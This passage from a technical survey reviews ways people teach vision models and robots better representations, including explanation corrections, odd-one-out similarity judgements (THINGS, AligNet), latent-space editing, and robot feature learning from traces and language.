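People can also point to the evidence that a model should use, instead of marking what is irrelevant. In ClickMe, an online game, players marked the parts of ImageNet pictures that helped to identify the object. The game produced nearly half a million maps of these parts, the largest collection of such guidance for photographs.

*Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Fel et al., 2022) compared human maps of which parts of an image matter with the attribution maps of 84 networks. As networks had become more accurate, their maps had come to agree less with the human ones. Fel and colleagues then trained networks with an added loss that penalizes differences between the two maps, a method they call harmonization. This improved both agreement with people and classification accuracy. Human guidance therefore doesn't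 have to reduce accuracy, at least when there are this many human maps.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, studied the opposite case, with only a few dozen or a few hundred training images. They argue that it is easier to point out the right reason than to list every wrong one. They also doubt that attribution maps are a reliable measure of what a model uses, so their method compares the network's internal features instead. It alternates between two steps:

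- The whole network trains on the task labels as usual.
- The network processes the image twice, once in full and once with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out. A layer inserted before the final classifier learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of the highlighted region. The other weights stay fixed in this step.

Tao and Shokri tested the method on drawings of triangles pointing up or down, simple drawings of foxes and cats, and photographs of two similar bird species, indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks. The birds differ mainly in beak size, so the explanation was a small box around the beak. In one version of the bird test, the training images also contained a red or green square that indicated the species, but the test images didn't. The table shows average accuracy on the test images.

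| Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Tao and Shokri's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 triangles | 68.7% | 64.3% | 87.4% |
| 50 foxes and cats | 59.4% | 61.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| 60 birds | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| 60 birds with coloured squares | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

The highlighted regions also made training more predictable. With 50 foxes and cats, two models trained by this method gave the same answer on 93% of test images on average, against 56% for models trained on labels alone. The models also seem to have learned the intended rule, which was that foxes had triangular heads and cats had round ones. When the researchers removed the bodies, accuracy was 77%, against 59% with labels alone.

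Separating the two steps made a clear difference on the birds. Training on both losses at once gave only 77.2% with 60 images, which fits Tao and Shokri's argument that the two losses can pull the weights in opposite directions. The comparison with the gradient penalty is less certain, because the researchers describe searching over learning rates only for their own method, and they used small networks that were not pretrained on photographs.

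### Which corrections work best?

The best type of correction depends on the shortcut and the amount of training data. When the shortcut occupies a separate part of the image, as the grey squares do, masks work well, and it matters little whether they are used to change the loss or the data. When the shortcut is a property of the relevant object, such as its colour, correcting concepts has worked much better than masks. With very few training images, highlighting the right evidence has given the largest gains.

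A direct comparison on ordinary photographs shows smaller benefits. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained a network to label the person in a photograph as male or female, a task on which models often rely on the surroundings. They had 1,830 images and simulated feedback by marking everything outside stored outlines of the people as irrelevant. The table shows some of the results, all measured with Grad-CAM. The overlap score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the highlighted area matches the person's outline.

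| Method | Accuracy | Overlap with the person | Share of attribution on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 74.6% | 0.32 | 74% |
| CAIPI, uncertain images, one copy each | 75.4% | 0.34 | 70% |
| CAIPI, confident images, five copies each | 66.1% | 0.50 | 58% |
| Gradient penalty, confident images | 71.1% | 0.33 | 67% |
| Both methods, confident images, one copy each | 73.3% | 0.49 | 51% |

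The CAIPI setting with the best overlap lost 8.5 points of accuracy. The most accurate setting gained 0.8 points, or about two of the 257 test images, but barely changed the map. Combining the two methods gave the best balance, greatly improving the map for a loss of 1.3 points. With another explanation method, the combination slightly exceeded the original accuracy, at 74.9%.

Satriani and colleagues also report that errors became fairer in the CAIPI setting with the best overlap, where women's share of the misclassified people fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But the errors became more evenly divided because the model got worse for both groups. Misclassified women rose from about 14% to 18% of all test images, and misclassified men from about 12% to 16%.

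Correcting explanations for images that the model classified correctly and confidently usually improved the maps more than correcting explanations for images it was uncertain about. Active learning normally selects uncertain images, so it would tend to miss cases where only the explanation reveals the problem.

The test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so the study doesn't show whether the corrected models would do better on photographs taken in new surroundings. The maps can't show this either, because an explanation can improve without the model relying less on the background.

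Most of these experiments simulated the corrections from stored masks or known rules. A simulated user marks every irrelevant region correctly, and the order of the images doesn't affect its answers, as it might a person's. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) did test a related system with 12 people, who corrected the labels that a model gave to regions of outdoor scenes. The interface showed them where the model was uncertain or seemed to rely on colour or texture, and the program copied their corrections to similar regions in other images. In a separate test, where the training data linked blue with sky, the system reduced errors on blue buildings by 41%.

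## Can similarity judgements reorganise a whole representation?

Someone who labels a concept or corrects an explanation has to know which property they mean, which is difficult when the problem is how the whole representation is arranged. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that one standard network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. People can tell that a lizard belongs with other animals, but correcting this with concept labels would require listing the properties that animals share. With similarity judgements, people only say which things go together, and training determines which properties to emphasise.

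Task labels don't determine this arrangement. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes has to keep the classes apart, but it can arrange them in any way. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that the training objective doesn't require tabby cats to be closer to other cats than to raccoons.

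An early attempt to use human judgements came from psychology. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) describes a method that keeps a trained network's features fixed and learns a weight for each one to best reproduce people's ratings of how similar two images are.

### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. The choice implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair, by whatever criteria the person finds natural. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects with one photograph each. Those objects can form more than a billion triplets, and people have judged less than 0.5% of these.

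A network's answer to the same question comes from its representation. The similarity *Sᵢⱼ* of images *i* and *j* is the dot product of their representations: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. A softmax function then turns the three similarities into probabilities:

*p*(*k* is the odd one out) = exp(*Sᵢⱼ*) / [exp(*Sᵢⱼ*) + exp(*Sᵢₖ*) + exp(*Sⱼₖ*)].

The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the person's choice, averaged over the triplets.

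Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, one for a sandy background and one for being a mammal. The fox is (1.5, 1), the starfish (1.5, 0) and the cat (0, 1). Training then halves the first number and multiplies the second by 1.5 (all the numbers are invented):

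| Odd one out | Remaining pair | Similarity before | Probability before | Similarity after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Fox and starfish | 2.25 | 71.8% | 0.56 | 14.3% |
| Starfish | Fox and cat | 1.00 | 20.6% | 2.25 | 77.5% |
| Fox | Starfish and cat | 0.00 | 7.6% | 0.00 | 8.2% |

The loss for the human answer falls from 1.58 to 0.25, although nobody mentioned mammals or backgrounds. As with ratings of whole outputs, we can't tell from a single answer why someone gave it. We need many other triplets to tell whether people were thinking of fur, legs or life on land.

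### Keeping the distinctions that people weren't asked about

The change in this example is a simple case of an affine transform, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, which multiplies a representation by a matrix *W* and adds a constant *b*. In their 2023 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted such transforms to the THINGS judgements. Their first version, which they call naive, had only the usual penalty on large weights. It brought the models much closer to people, but made them far worse at learning new classes from five examples each. The table shows the results for a large CLIP model:

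| Measure | Original | Naive transform | Regularised transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy with five examples per class | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection score | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

The naive transform scrambled the fine detail, and only 12.2% of images kept the same nearest neighbour. THINGS triplets combine randomly chosen objects, so the answers mostly reflect broad categories such as animals and vehicles, and hardly ever depend on the difference between two breeds of dog. A penalty on all large weights shrinks the directions that the judgements don't depend on, including those that separate the breeds.

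The remedy is to penalise departures from the original representation instead. The new penalty is

λ‖*W* − *wI*‖²,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a representation unchanged, and *w* is the average of the numbers on the diagonal of *W*. Stretching everything by the same factor costs nothing. Stretching one direction more than another does have a cost, so training only does it when the judgements give a reason. In the fox example, the diagonal of *W* contains 0.5 and 1.5, so *w* is 1 and the penalty is 0.5λ.

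With this penalty alone, 73.7% of images kept their nearest neighbour. The regularised transform in the table, gLocal, adds a loss term that compares each image's neighbours before and after the transform, which raised the figure to 76.3%.

The researchers also tried training on deliberately wrong answers, in which the odd one out was never the image people had chosen. This either left the representation unchanged or made it substantially worse for other tasks, so the benefit depends on people's real answers. The method did less for models trained only on ImageNet labels, which improved at recognising broad categories but hardly at all on the other tasks with few examples. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these models lack some of the concepts people use to organise objects. A linear transform can change how much a representation emphasises a feature, but it can't add a missing one.

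### A teacher that stands in for people

Retraining the whole network could change more than a linear transform can, but 1,854 photographs are too few for that. When the researchers retrained models directly on THINGS, accuracy at learning ImageNet classes from one example fell below that of the original models in almost every run. Their 2025 method therefore uses the human answers to build a teacher model, which then judges a much larger set of images:

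1. **Fit the teacher.** The researchers took SigLIP-So400m, a model trained to match images with text, and kept its weights fixed. They fitted an affine transform to the THINGS judgements, with the same penalty for departing from the original representation.
2. **Generate judgements.** They applied the teacher to ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs and grouped these into clusters. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three possible answers. They call the resulting dataset AligNet.
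3. **Train the students.** They retrained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

The probabilities matter because people often disagree, as they do when given some lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle. Each THINGS response records only one choice, so the researchers first used a statistical model of all the responses to estimate how likely people were to give each answer. The teacher learned from these estimates, so it could teach the students which triplets are ambiguous.

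Each student minimises

average *D*(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities) + λ‖θ − θ\*‖²,

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, θ are the student's weights and θ\* are its weights before this training. The second term does the same job as the penalty on *W*, but for every weight in the network.

### How far the models moved towards human judgements

On THINGS triplets held back from training, the teacher matched the human choice 61.7% of the time, up from 44.2% before the transform. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the best achievable score is about 66.67% because people disagree with each other. The transform therefore closed more than three quarters of the gap between the teacher's original score and the best achievable one. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that the students' scores began between 34.8% and 51.2% and ended between 59.4% and 62.5%.

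Since THINGS mostly tests broad categories, the researchers collected a second dataset, Levels, from 473 people. Each triplet contains images from three different categories, three images from the same category, or two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet. The table shows how often each model picked the majority's choice before and after training on AligNet.

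| Model and its original training | Three categories | One category | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, class labels | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| CapPa, writing captions | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
| SigLIP, matching images with text | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| DINOv1, images without labels | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
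| DINOv2, images without labels | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| Agreement between people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The largest gains came on triplets from three categories, which most resemble the THINGS triplets. ViT-L went from barely better than guessing to the best score. Most models also improved on triplets from a single category. This surprised the researchers, because neither the teacher nor the students had learned from human judgements about such fine distinctions.

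Several models scored higher than the human figure, which measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the other four. A model trained on the pooled answers of thousands of people can come closer to the typical response than an individual with personal quirks, so the higher scores don't mean that the models judge similarity better than people do.

The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. People take longer over triplets on which they disagree. For triplets from three categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards.

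To test how much of this came from the human judgements, the researchers repeated the whole procedure with a teacher that had never learned from THINGS. On triplets from three categories, ViT-L then reached 57.8% instead of 68.6%, and DINOv2 fell to 49.4%, below its original score. The researchers also trained two versions of a smaller classifier, one with each teacher, and picked 200 pairs of images on which the versions disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the images in each pair were in content. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the human-aligned version had placed closer together.

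### Do the new representations help with other tasks?

People might group lizards with foxes for reasons that don't help a classifier, so Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on ordinary image classification, training only a new linear layer on top of each representation. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. For DINOv2 on a dataset of pet breeds, it rose 2.7-fold.

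Training on AligNet improved every model on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which test performance under data shift. These benchmarks divide broad classes into subgroups and use different subgroups for training and testing. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. The training also raised every model's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Results were mixed for blurred or noisy photographs and for drawings and sculptures, with an average gain of less than two points and slightly lower scores for the SigLIP models.

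BREEDS shows that a model can recognise unfamiliar kinds of dog, which is a different problem from recognising a familiar bird on an unusual background. A representation that puts poodles near Dalmatians helps directly with unfamiliar dogs. It would help with the bird only if it also reduced the influence of the background, and BREEDS doesn't isolate that influence.

Human judgements also account for only part of the gains. In the control experiment, the teacher without human judgements produced most of the improvement in one-shot accuracy, so much of it comes from copying a strong model on well-chosen triplets. The human-aligned teacher added a small but consistent benefit, improving results in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. Drawing triplets at random instead of from clusters gave clearly worse one-shot results.

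The human contribution may be larger on BREEDS. The teacher's underlying model improved when the researchers retrained it on the judgements it had helped to generate, and some students outperformed that model on one of the benchmarks. Both results would be unlikely if the students were only copying the general abilities of a stronger model.

The researchers also trained a network on AligNet alone, starting from random weights. It did almost as well as the other students on THINGS and on two of the BREEDS benchmarks. But with one example per ImageNet class it reached about 27% accuracy, while a SigLIP model of the same size reached 56%. Similarity judgements can therefore teach a network how broad categories relate, but the network still needs other training to learn the details that distinguish classes.

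### Similarity depends on the context

A fixed representation always gives the same two images the same similarity, but people's judgements change with what else they have in mind. Among a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, the dog is the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. But if people first have to think about a deer, the horse becomes more important, and they pick the canoe.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a model that takes this into account. It computes the similarity of images *i* and *j* in context *c* as

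*s* = *xᵢ*ᵀ *A_c* *xⱼ*,

where *A_c* is a matrix that a small network calculates from the context image. With a deer as the context, *A_c* can give more weight to the directions that encode animals and less to those that encode vehicles. A penalty keeps the matrix close to the identity, so the context adjusts the original similarities without replacing them.

The researchers tested the approach on three models that had been trained on AligNet. Refitting each model to the new task without the context gave accuracies of 58.5% to 59.8%. Using the context raised them to between 67.2% and 68.7%, a relative gain of about 15%. This suggests that some of the disagreement left after training on AligNet comes from using the same similarities in every situation, and that more judgements of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

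However, the data make context look especially useful. In the original experiment, people saw an image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined those two with a rejected image, which they treated as the odd one out. The right answer therefore depended on the central image, which only the context-sensitive model was given. The participants also never said that the two images they picked resembled each other, and two pictures can both resemble a deer for different reasons.

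Developers also have to decide whose similarity judgements a model should learn. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that representations may differ systematically between individuals and cultures, and that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions that might be better left out of a technical system. A teacher model fitted to pooled answers reproduces the typical response, so capturing how a specialist groups skin lesions would require separate judgements from specialists.

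### Does a better arrangement give clearer features?

A representation can place every animal near other animals while its individual features remain hard to understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people understand the features of six vision models. They extracted the features with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heat maps of where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. In separate trials, they described the feature in words.

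On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a ViT-B model trained on class labels scored 86. The four newer general-purpose models of similar size scored 71 to 80. DINOv2 had the lowest score, and descriptions of its features varied most from person to person. Participants were nonetheless most confident in those descriptions, so a feature can seem clear to people who have misunderstood it.

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, compared models' interpretability with their agreement with human similarity judgements. Models whose representations matched people's broad categories tended to have features that were easier to understand. Agreement on fine perceptual similarity was high for all the models and didn't predict which ones had features that were easier to understand. This gives some reason to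 expect that training on broad similarity judgements would improve interpretability, since AligNet changed models most in their broad similarity structure.

But a correlation across a handful of models is weak evidence for this. It also seems hard to reconcile with the Levels results, where a ViT-B trained on class labels originally agreed with people on only 36.1% of triplets from three categories, against 57.4% for DINOv2. The ViT-B models may have been trained differently, or the measures of agreement may differ. The longer study by Colin and colleagues also found that features were easier to understand when they were active in a small part of the image. A direct test would compare the same model's features before and after training on similarity judgements.

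### Moving points by hand

Odd-one-out answers change the arrangement indirectly. *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geißler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) lets people rearrange a classifier's latent space, the space of its internal representations, themselves while the classifier is training.

Users see a scatter plot in which each dot is an example and each colour is a class. A black border marks a misclassified example, and a cross marks the centre of each class. Users can drag a single dot, or drag a cross to move its whole class. A small extra layer reduces the network's representation to the plot's two coordinates. The researchers freeze this layer after the first pass through the data, so later movements on the plot reflect changes in the network rather than in how the plot is drawn.

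The program measures three things about the user's arrangement: where the class centres are, how tightly each class clusters, and how far apart the classes are. It uses these measures because two coordinates don't contain enough information to recover a full representation. A human loss penalises the network for differing from the arrangement on these measures. Training combines this loss with the usual task loss, using a balance setting of 0.5 in the study, and adds a small penalty to keep the representation at a consistent scale. If a user drags "bird" away from "airplane", the network's weights change over the next few passes to move the two classes apart, unless the task loss opposes this too strongly.

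Fourteen people tried the tool on two tasks, classifying small photographs into ten classes and recognising 13 physical activities from wearable sensors. Participants could rearrange the plot after each model had trained for 25 passes through the data, and again after 30, 35 and 40 passes. They received no advice on strategy.

The best participant raised accuracy on the photographs by 1.6 percentage points over ordinary training, to 87.3%. The best result on the activities was a gain of 2.2 points, to 75%. Geißler and colleagues report that even the worst participant's models did better than those trained the ordinary way. The first rearrangement usually had the largest effect. Participants rated the workload as low, but some couldn't tell whether their changes were helping.

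Participants also disagreed about what a good arrangement looks like. Most pulled stray dots towards the centre of their class, and many moved the classes further apart. Others moved related classes together, with animals on one side and vehicles on the other, which is closer to what AligNet does. One participant separated similar classes and then decided to try the opposite.

If such different strategies all beat ordinary training, the gain may come less from human intuition than from the extra loss, which rewards compact, well-separated classes no matter who arranges them. The study did not include a comparison in which a program arranged the clusters automatically. Participants also saw the accuracy on the validation images after each round, and the researchers computed the final scores on the same images, so those scores may be slightly inflated.

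The plot also limits what people can contribute. If a bird image appears among the airplanes, people can't tell from the plot whether the network put it there because of the shape of its wing or the sky behind it. Dragging the dot away, like giving a task label, doesn't specify which feature the network should use.

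## How does a person teach a robot a feature it lacks?

Robots that learn people's preferences often start from a short list of features that a designer wrote. If a user cares about something that isn't on the list, someone has to add it. Researchers have tried letting users add features by guiding the robot's arm, comparing its movements, or correcting it in words.

### Why new weights can't replace a missing feature

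In reward learning, the robot gives every possible path a score, called the reward, and takes the path with the highest one. The reward is often a weighted sum,

*R*(τ) = Σᵢ θᵢ Φᵢ(τ),

where τ is a path, Φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature *i* added up along the path, and θᵢ is its weight. The robot estimates the weights from demonstrations or corrections.

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a table on which a laptop is lying, and its only features are path length and height above the table. The last column shows a feature that the robot lacks (the numbers are invented):

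| Path | Length | Height | Closeness to the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, over the laptop | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Curved, around the laptop | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Curved, but still over the laptop | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The user wants the second path. It has the same length and height as the third, so the two get equal rewards whatever the weights are. The second path can earn a higher reward than the first only if the robot gives length a positive weight, but then the robot would take detours across an empty table too. If the robot had the missing feature and gave every feature a weight of −1, the rewards for the three paths would be −1.8, −1.5 and −2.0, and the robot would go around the laptop.

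A neural network could instead learn the reward directly from the positions of the joints and objects, without a list of features. But a demonstration that goes around the laptop is also consistent with a preference for curved paths. Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argue that demonstrations teach a robot how to do a task, and only indirectly what matters in it. They propose that people first teach the robot features, which it then uses to learn particular tasks.

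### Noticing that a feature is missing

If the user pushes the arm sideways to avoid the laptop, the path gets longer. A robot that treats its feature list as complete may then wrongly increase the weight on length.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to detect that a robot lacks a feature. The method models people as choosing a path τ with probability proportional to exp(β*R*(τ)), where *R*(τ) is the path's reward. If β is 0, people choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the path with the highest reward. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance, but this one estimates it together with the weights on the reward's features. A low β for every possible set of weights suggests that a feature is missing.

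The researchers illustrated this with a robot that had features for efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop:

- A perfect simulated demonstration of keeping a cup near the table gave the right weights and a high β.
- A real person's less exact demonstration of the same thing gave the right weights and a somewhat lower β.
- A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body, for which the robot had no feature, gave the lowest values of β and left all the weights about equally likely.

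A push during a task needs a faster calculation. The robot compares the push *a* with *a*\*, the most efficient push that would have changed the known features in the same way. Its confidence in its features is proportional to

1 / (‖*a*‖² − ‖*a*\*‖²).

If the user pushed with a strength of 5 when 1 would have been enough, the difference between the squared strengths is 24. If 4.9 was needed, the difference is only 0.99, and the confidence is about 24 times higher than in the first case. A user who pushes much harder than the known features can explain was probably trying to change something else.

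The test can produce both false positives and false negatives. Bobu and Peng point out that a clumsy push or a badly learned feature can look like a sign of a missing feature. A robot with many features may also find a combination that happens to fit the push, and so overlook the missing one.

### Teaching the feature by moving the arm

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, introduced *feature traces*, movements along which the value of a feature steadily decreases. The exchange runs like this:

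1. The robot's confidence falls below a threshold, so it pauses and asks for traces.
2. The user holds the cup directly above the laptop, where closeness is highest, and guides the arm outwards until the distance feels safe. The user repeats this from other heights and in other directions.
3. The robot trains a small neural network φ to reproduce the order of the states in each trace.
4. It adds φ to its feature list with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to update the weight.
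5. It plans a new path.

For most features, the user doesn't have to give any numbers. Each state in a trace should simply have a higher value than every later one, so a trace with 31 states provides 465 comparisons. The network turns each comparison into a probability,

*P*(*s* ≻ *s*′) = exp φ(*s*) / [exp φ(*s*) + exp φ(*s*′)],

which has the same form as the reward model's formula for chatbots, but compares the values of one feature instead of whole answers. Training minimises

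*L* = − Σ log *P*(*s* ≻ *s*′) − λ Σ [log *P*(*s* ≻ *s*′) + log *P*(*s*′ ≻ *s*)].

The first sum covers ordered pairs from the same trace. If φ is 2 above the laptop and 1 further out, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss, or 1.31 if the values are reversed. The second sum pairs the starting points of different traces, and does the same for their end points. The values in each pair should be equal, so a pair adds 1.39 before multiplication by λ if they match and 1.63 if they differ by 1. Without this term, each trace could have its own scale.

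In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues extended the method to robots that start with no features. They tested it on a seven-joint arm by comparing the learned features with the intended ones at 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. Four traces were enough to teach distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. A feature for passing between two objects was harder, and the network learned only its general shape.

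Highly correlated raw inputs caused part of the difficulty. Training the network on both positions and orientations worked poorly, so the researchers had to give it one or the other, depending on the feature. A program that made this choice automatically was right about 85% of the time. Learning a feature from a small number of traces therefore depends partly on someone knowing which inputs are relevant.

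Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features in simulation, giving ten traces for each by dragging the arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to those taught by experts than to untrained ones. But nearly all the participants were men, all had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study shows that such people can teach a feature, but it didn't test whether they would identify the missing one themselves.

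### Do the taught features improve the reward?

The researchers compared this method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to find a reward that explains people's demonstrations. They gave this baseline more data, since its demonstrations averaged 61 states and the feature traces averaged 31. When the robot had to learn everything from scratch, the baseline received 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations for tasks with one, two or three features. The feature-trace method received up to ten traces per feature and one, two or three demonstrations. The table shows how close the learned rewards were to the true ones.

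| What the robot had to learn | Teachers of the features | Result compared with demonstrations alone |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Experts, on the real arm | Closer at every amount of data |
| One missing feature | Novices, in simulation | Closer |
| One to three features from scratch | Experts, on the real arm | Closer overall, though the paths were no better when only one simple feature mattered |
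| One to three features from scratch | Novices, in simulation | No significant difference |

Feature traces produce these gains partly because they start with the coffee over the laptop. A good demonstration never takes it there, so it provides little information about what is wrong with doing so. Traces also teach the robot about closeness to the laptop separately from how much closeness matters compared with path length.

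The last row is the main evidence against the method. Each feature taught by novices contained errors, and combining several of them removed the method's advantage. But the comparison disadvantaged the novices, because the baseline learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, while the novices had to judge three-dimensional distances on a flat screen. Even in the successful novice test, experts supplied the pushes that set the final weights.

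### Asking which movements are alike

Similarity judgements can teach a robot several features at once. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three robot movements and asked which two were most alike, as in the odd-one-out task for photographs. Two movements that keep a cup low and away from a laptop may be alike in what matters even if they take different routes.

A network φ turns each movement into a list of numbers. If the person pairs movements *A* and *B* and leaves out *C*, training minimises

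max[*d*(*A*, *B*) − *d*(*A*, *C*) + α, 0] + max[*d*(*B*, *A*) − *d*(*B*, *C*) + α, 0],

where *d* is the squared distance between two lists. The loss is zero once *C* is further from both *A* and *B* than they are from each other, by at least the margin α. The robot then keeps φ fixed and learns a reward from it by asking which of two movements a particular user prefers.

An end-to-end method learns the features and the reward from preferences alone. If all the training preferences ignore the laptop, closeness to the laptop may never become a feature, and a later user who cares about laptops has to start again. Answers to similarity questions may retain the feature because they don't depend on one user's goal.

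In simulation, the researchers gave each method the same number of answers to learn features from. With 1,000 answers, the similarity method predicted the true features better than all the alternatives, including networks first trained on the preferences of one, 10 or 50 simulated people. Its rewards were also more accurate on 20 new sets of preferences. But with only 100 answers, it did no better than a random network on the robot-arm task. Networks first trained on other people's preferences often did worse than networks that started from random weights, which suggests that learning the wrong features can be worse than learning none.

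Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each about a simulated arm. The representation the network learned from their combined answers predicted the two intended features about twice as well as a random representation. It also predicted the participants' preferences significantly better, though the advantage was much smaller than with simulated users. A version trained without one person's similarity answers worked almost as well for that person, so people could share the work of teaching the features.

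But the comparison network in this study learned only from the preferences, while the similarity method also had 1,000 similarity answers, so the study doesn't show that real people's time is better spent on similarity questions than on more preferences. Some participants also struggled when one pair of movements matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. They had to decide which feature mattered more, so similarity judgements may not be fully separate from preferences.

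### Editing the feature list in words

If a feature has a name, a user may be able to add it with a sentence. A language model can also suggest the feature. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o compares a person's demonstration with the path that the robot currently rates highest, names one feature that could explain the difference, and writes code to calculate it. The robot then relearns its weights, and the program repeats the process if the paths still differ too much.

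The researchers scored paths from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). When the robot had to keep coffee away from a laptop and the destination changed after training, this method scored 0.90, compared with 0.40 for learning from the full list of positions and angles and 0.37 for random paths. However, the program used the true features to decide when the robot's path was close enough to the demonstration, a judgement that a user would have to make in practice.

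A method that only adds features can't correct one that is too narrow or no longer relevant. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* allows three kinds of edit. Suppose a robot has features for distance to its goal and to a fridge, and the user says "Don't burn yourself on the stove." GPT-4o then works through three steps:

1. **Add.** It checks whether the existing features cover the correction. Since they don't, it names a new feature, distance to the stove, and writes code for it.
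2. **Generalise.** It infers that the user wants to avoid burns, and widens the new feature from the stove to all heat sources.
3. **Mask.** It checks whether each feature is still relevant, and removes the fridge.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The researchers tested the method on a simulated grid, in scenarios that each required a particular edit or combination of edits. They compared it with Peng and colleagues' method, with a method that starts from a long list and only removes features, and with a single request to GPT-4o to rewrite the list. The table shows average scores on the same scale from 0 to 1.

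| Method | Needs adding | Needs generalising | Needs masking | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add only | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Mask only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Single rewrite | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Three separate edits | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The comparison with the single rewrite is the most informative because the single rewrite could also make any edit. Separating the steps made the language model more reliable, although it still made errors at each step in about 4% to 9% of separate trials. The scenarios don't show how often users need each kind of edit.

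Generalising was also easier than it would be in an ordinary kitchen, because the environment listed each object's properties and both the laptop and the phone already had the label "electronic". GPT-4o had to choose the right label, but the robot didn't have to recognise an unfamiliar electronic device.

A five-stage test with a simulated arm showed that good behaviour can hide a missing feature. In one stage, a phone overlapped a laptop, so a robot with a feature for the laptop but none for the phone avoided both. The user had no reason to object until the next stage, when the laptop was gone and the robot carried coffee over the phone.

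Twelve people also tried the system in simulation, typing corrections to make the robot follow preferences that the researchers had chosen. They rated it significantly higher than the add-only method for performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. The only significant difference from the mask-only method was in the ratings for understanding intent.

Words are less useful for preferences that are unusual or hard to describe. The system relies on GPT-4o's common sense, which may not match a particular user's reasons. The system also uses corrections only to choose features, so saying "Stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't directly increase the weight on a laptop feature the robot already has.

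### Does separate teaching save effort?

Feature traces give the clearest evidence that a person can teach a robot a feature it lacks. When one feature was missing, a few of these short movements were more useful than a similar number of full demonstrations, even with novice teachers. Similarity questions take a lot of effort before the robot learns any particular preference, so they make most sense when many users or tasks will share the representation.

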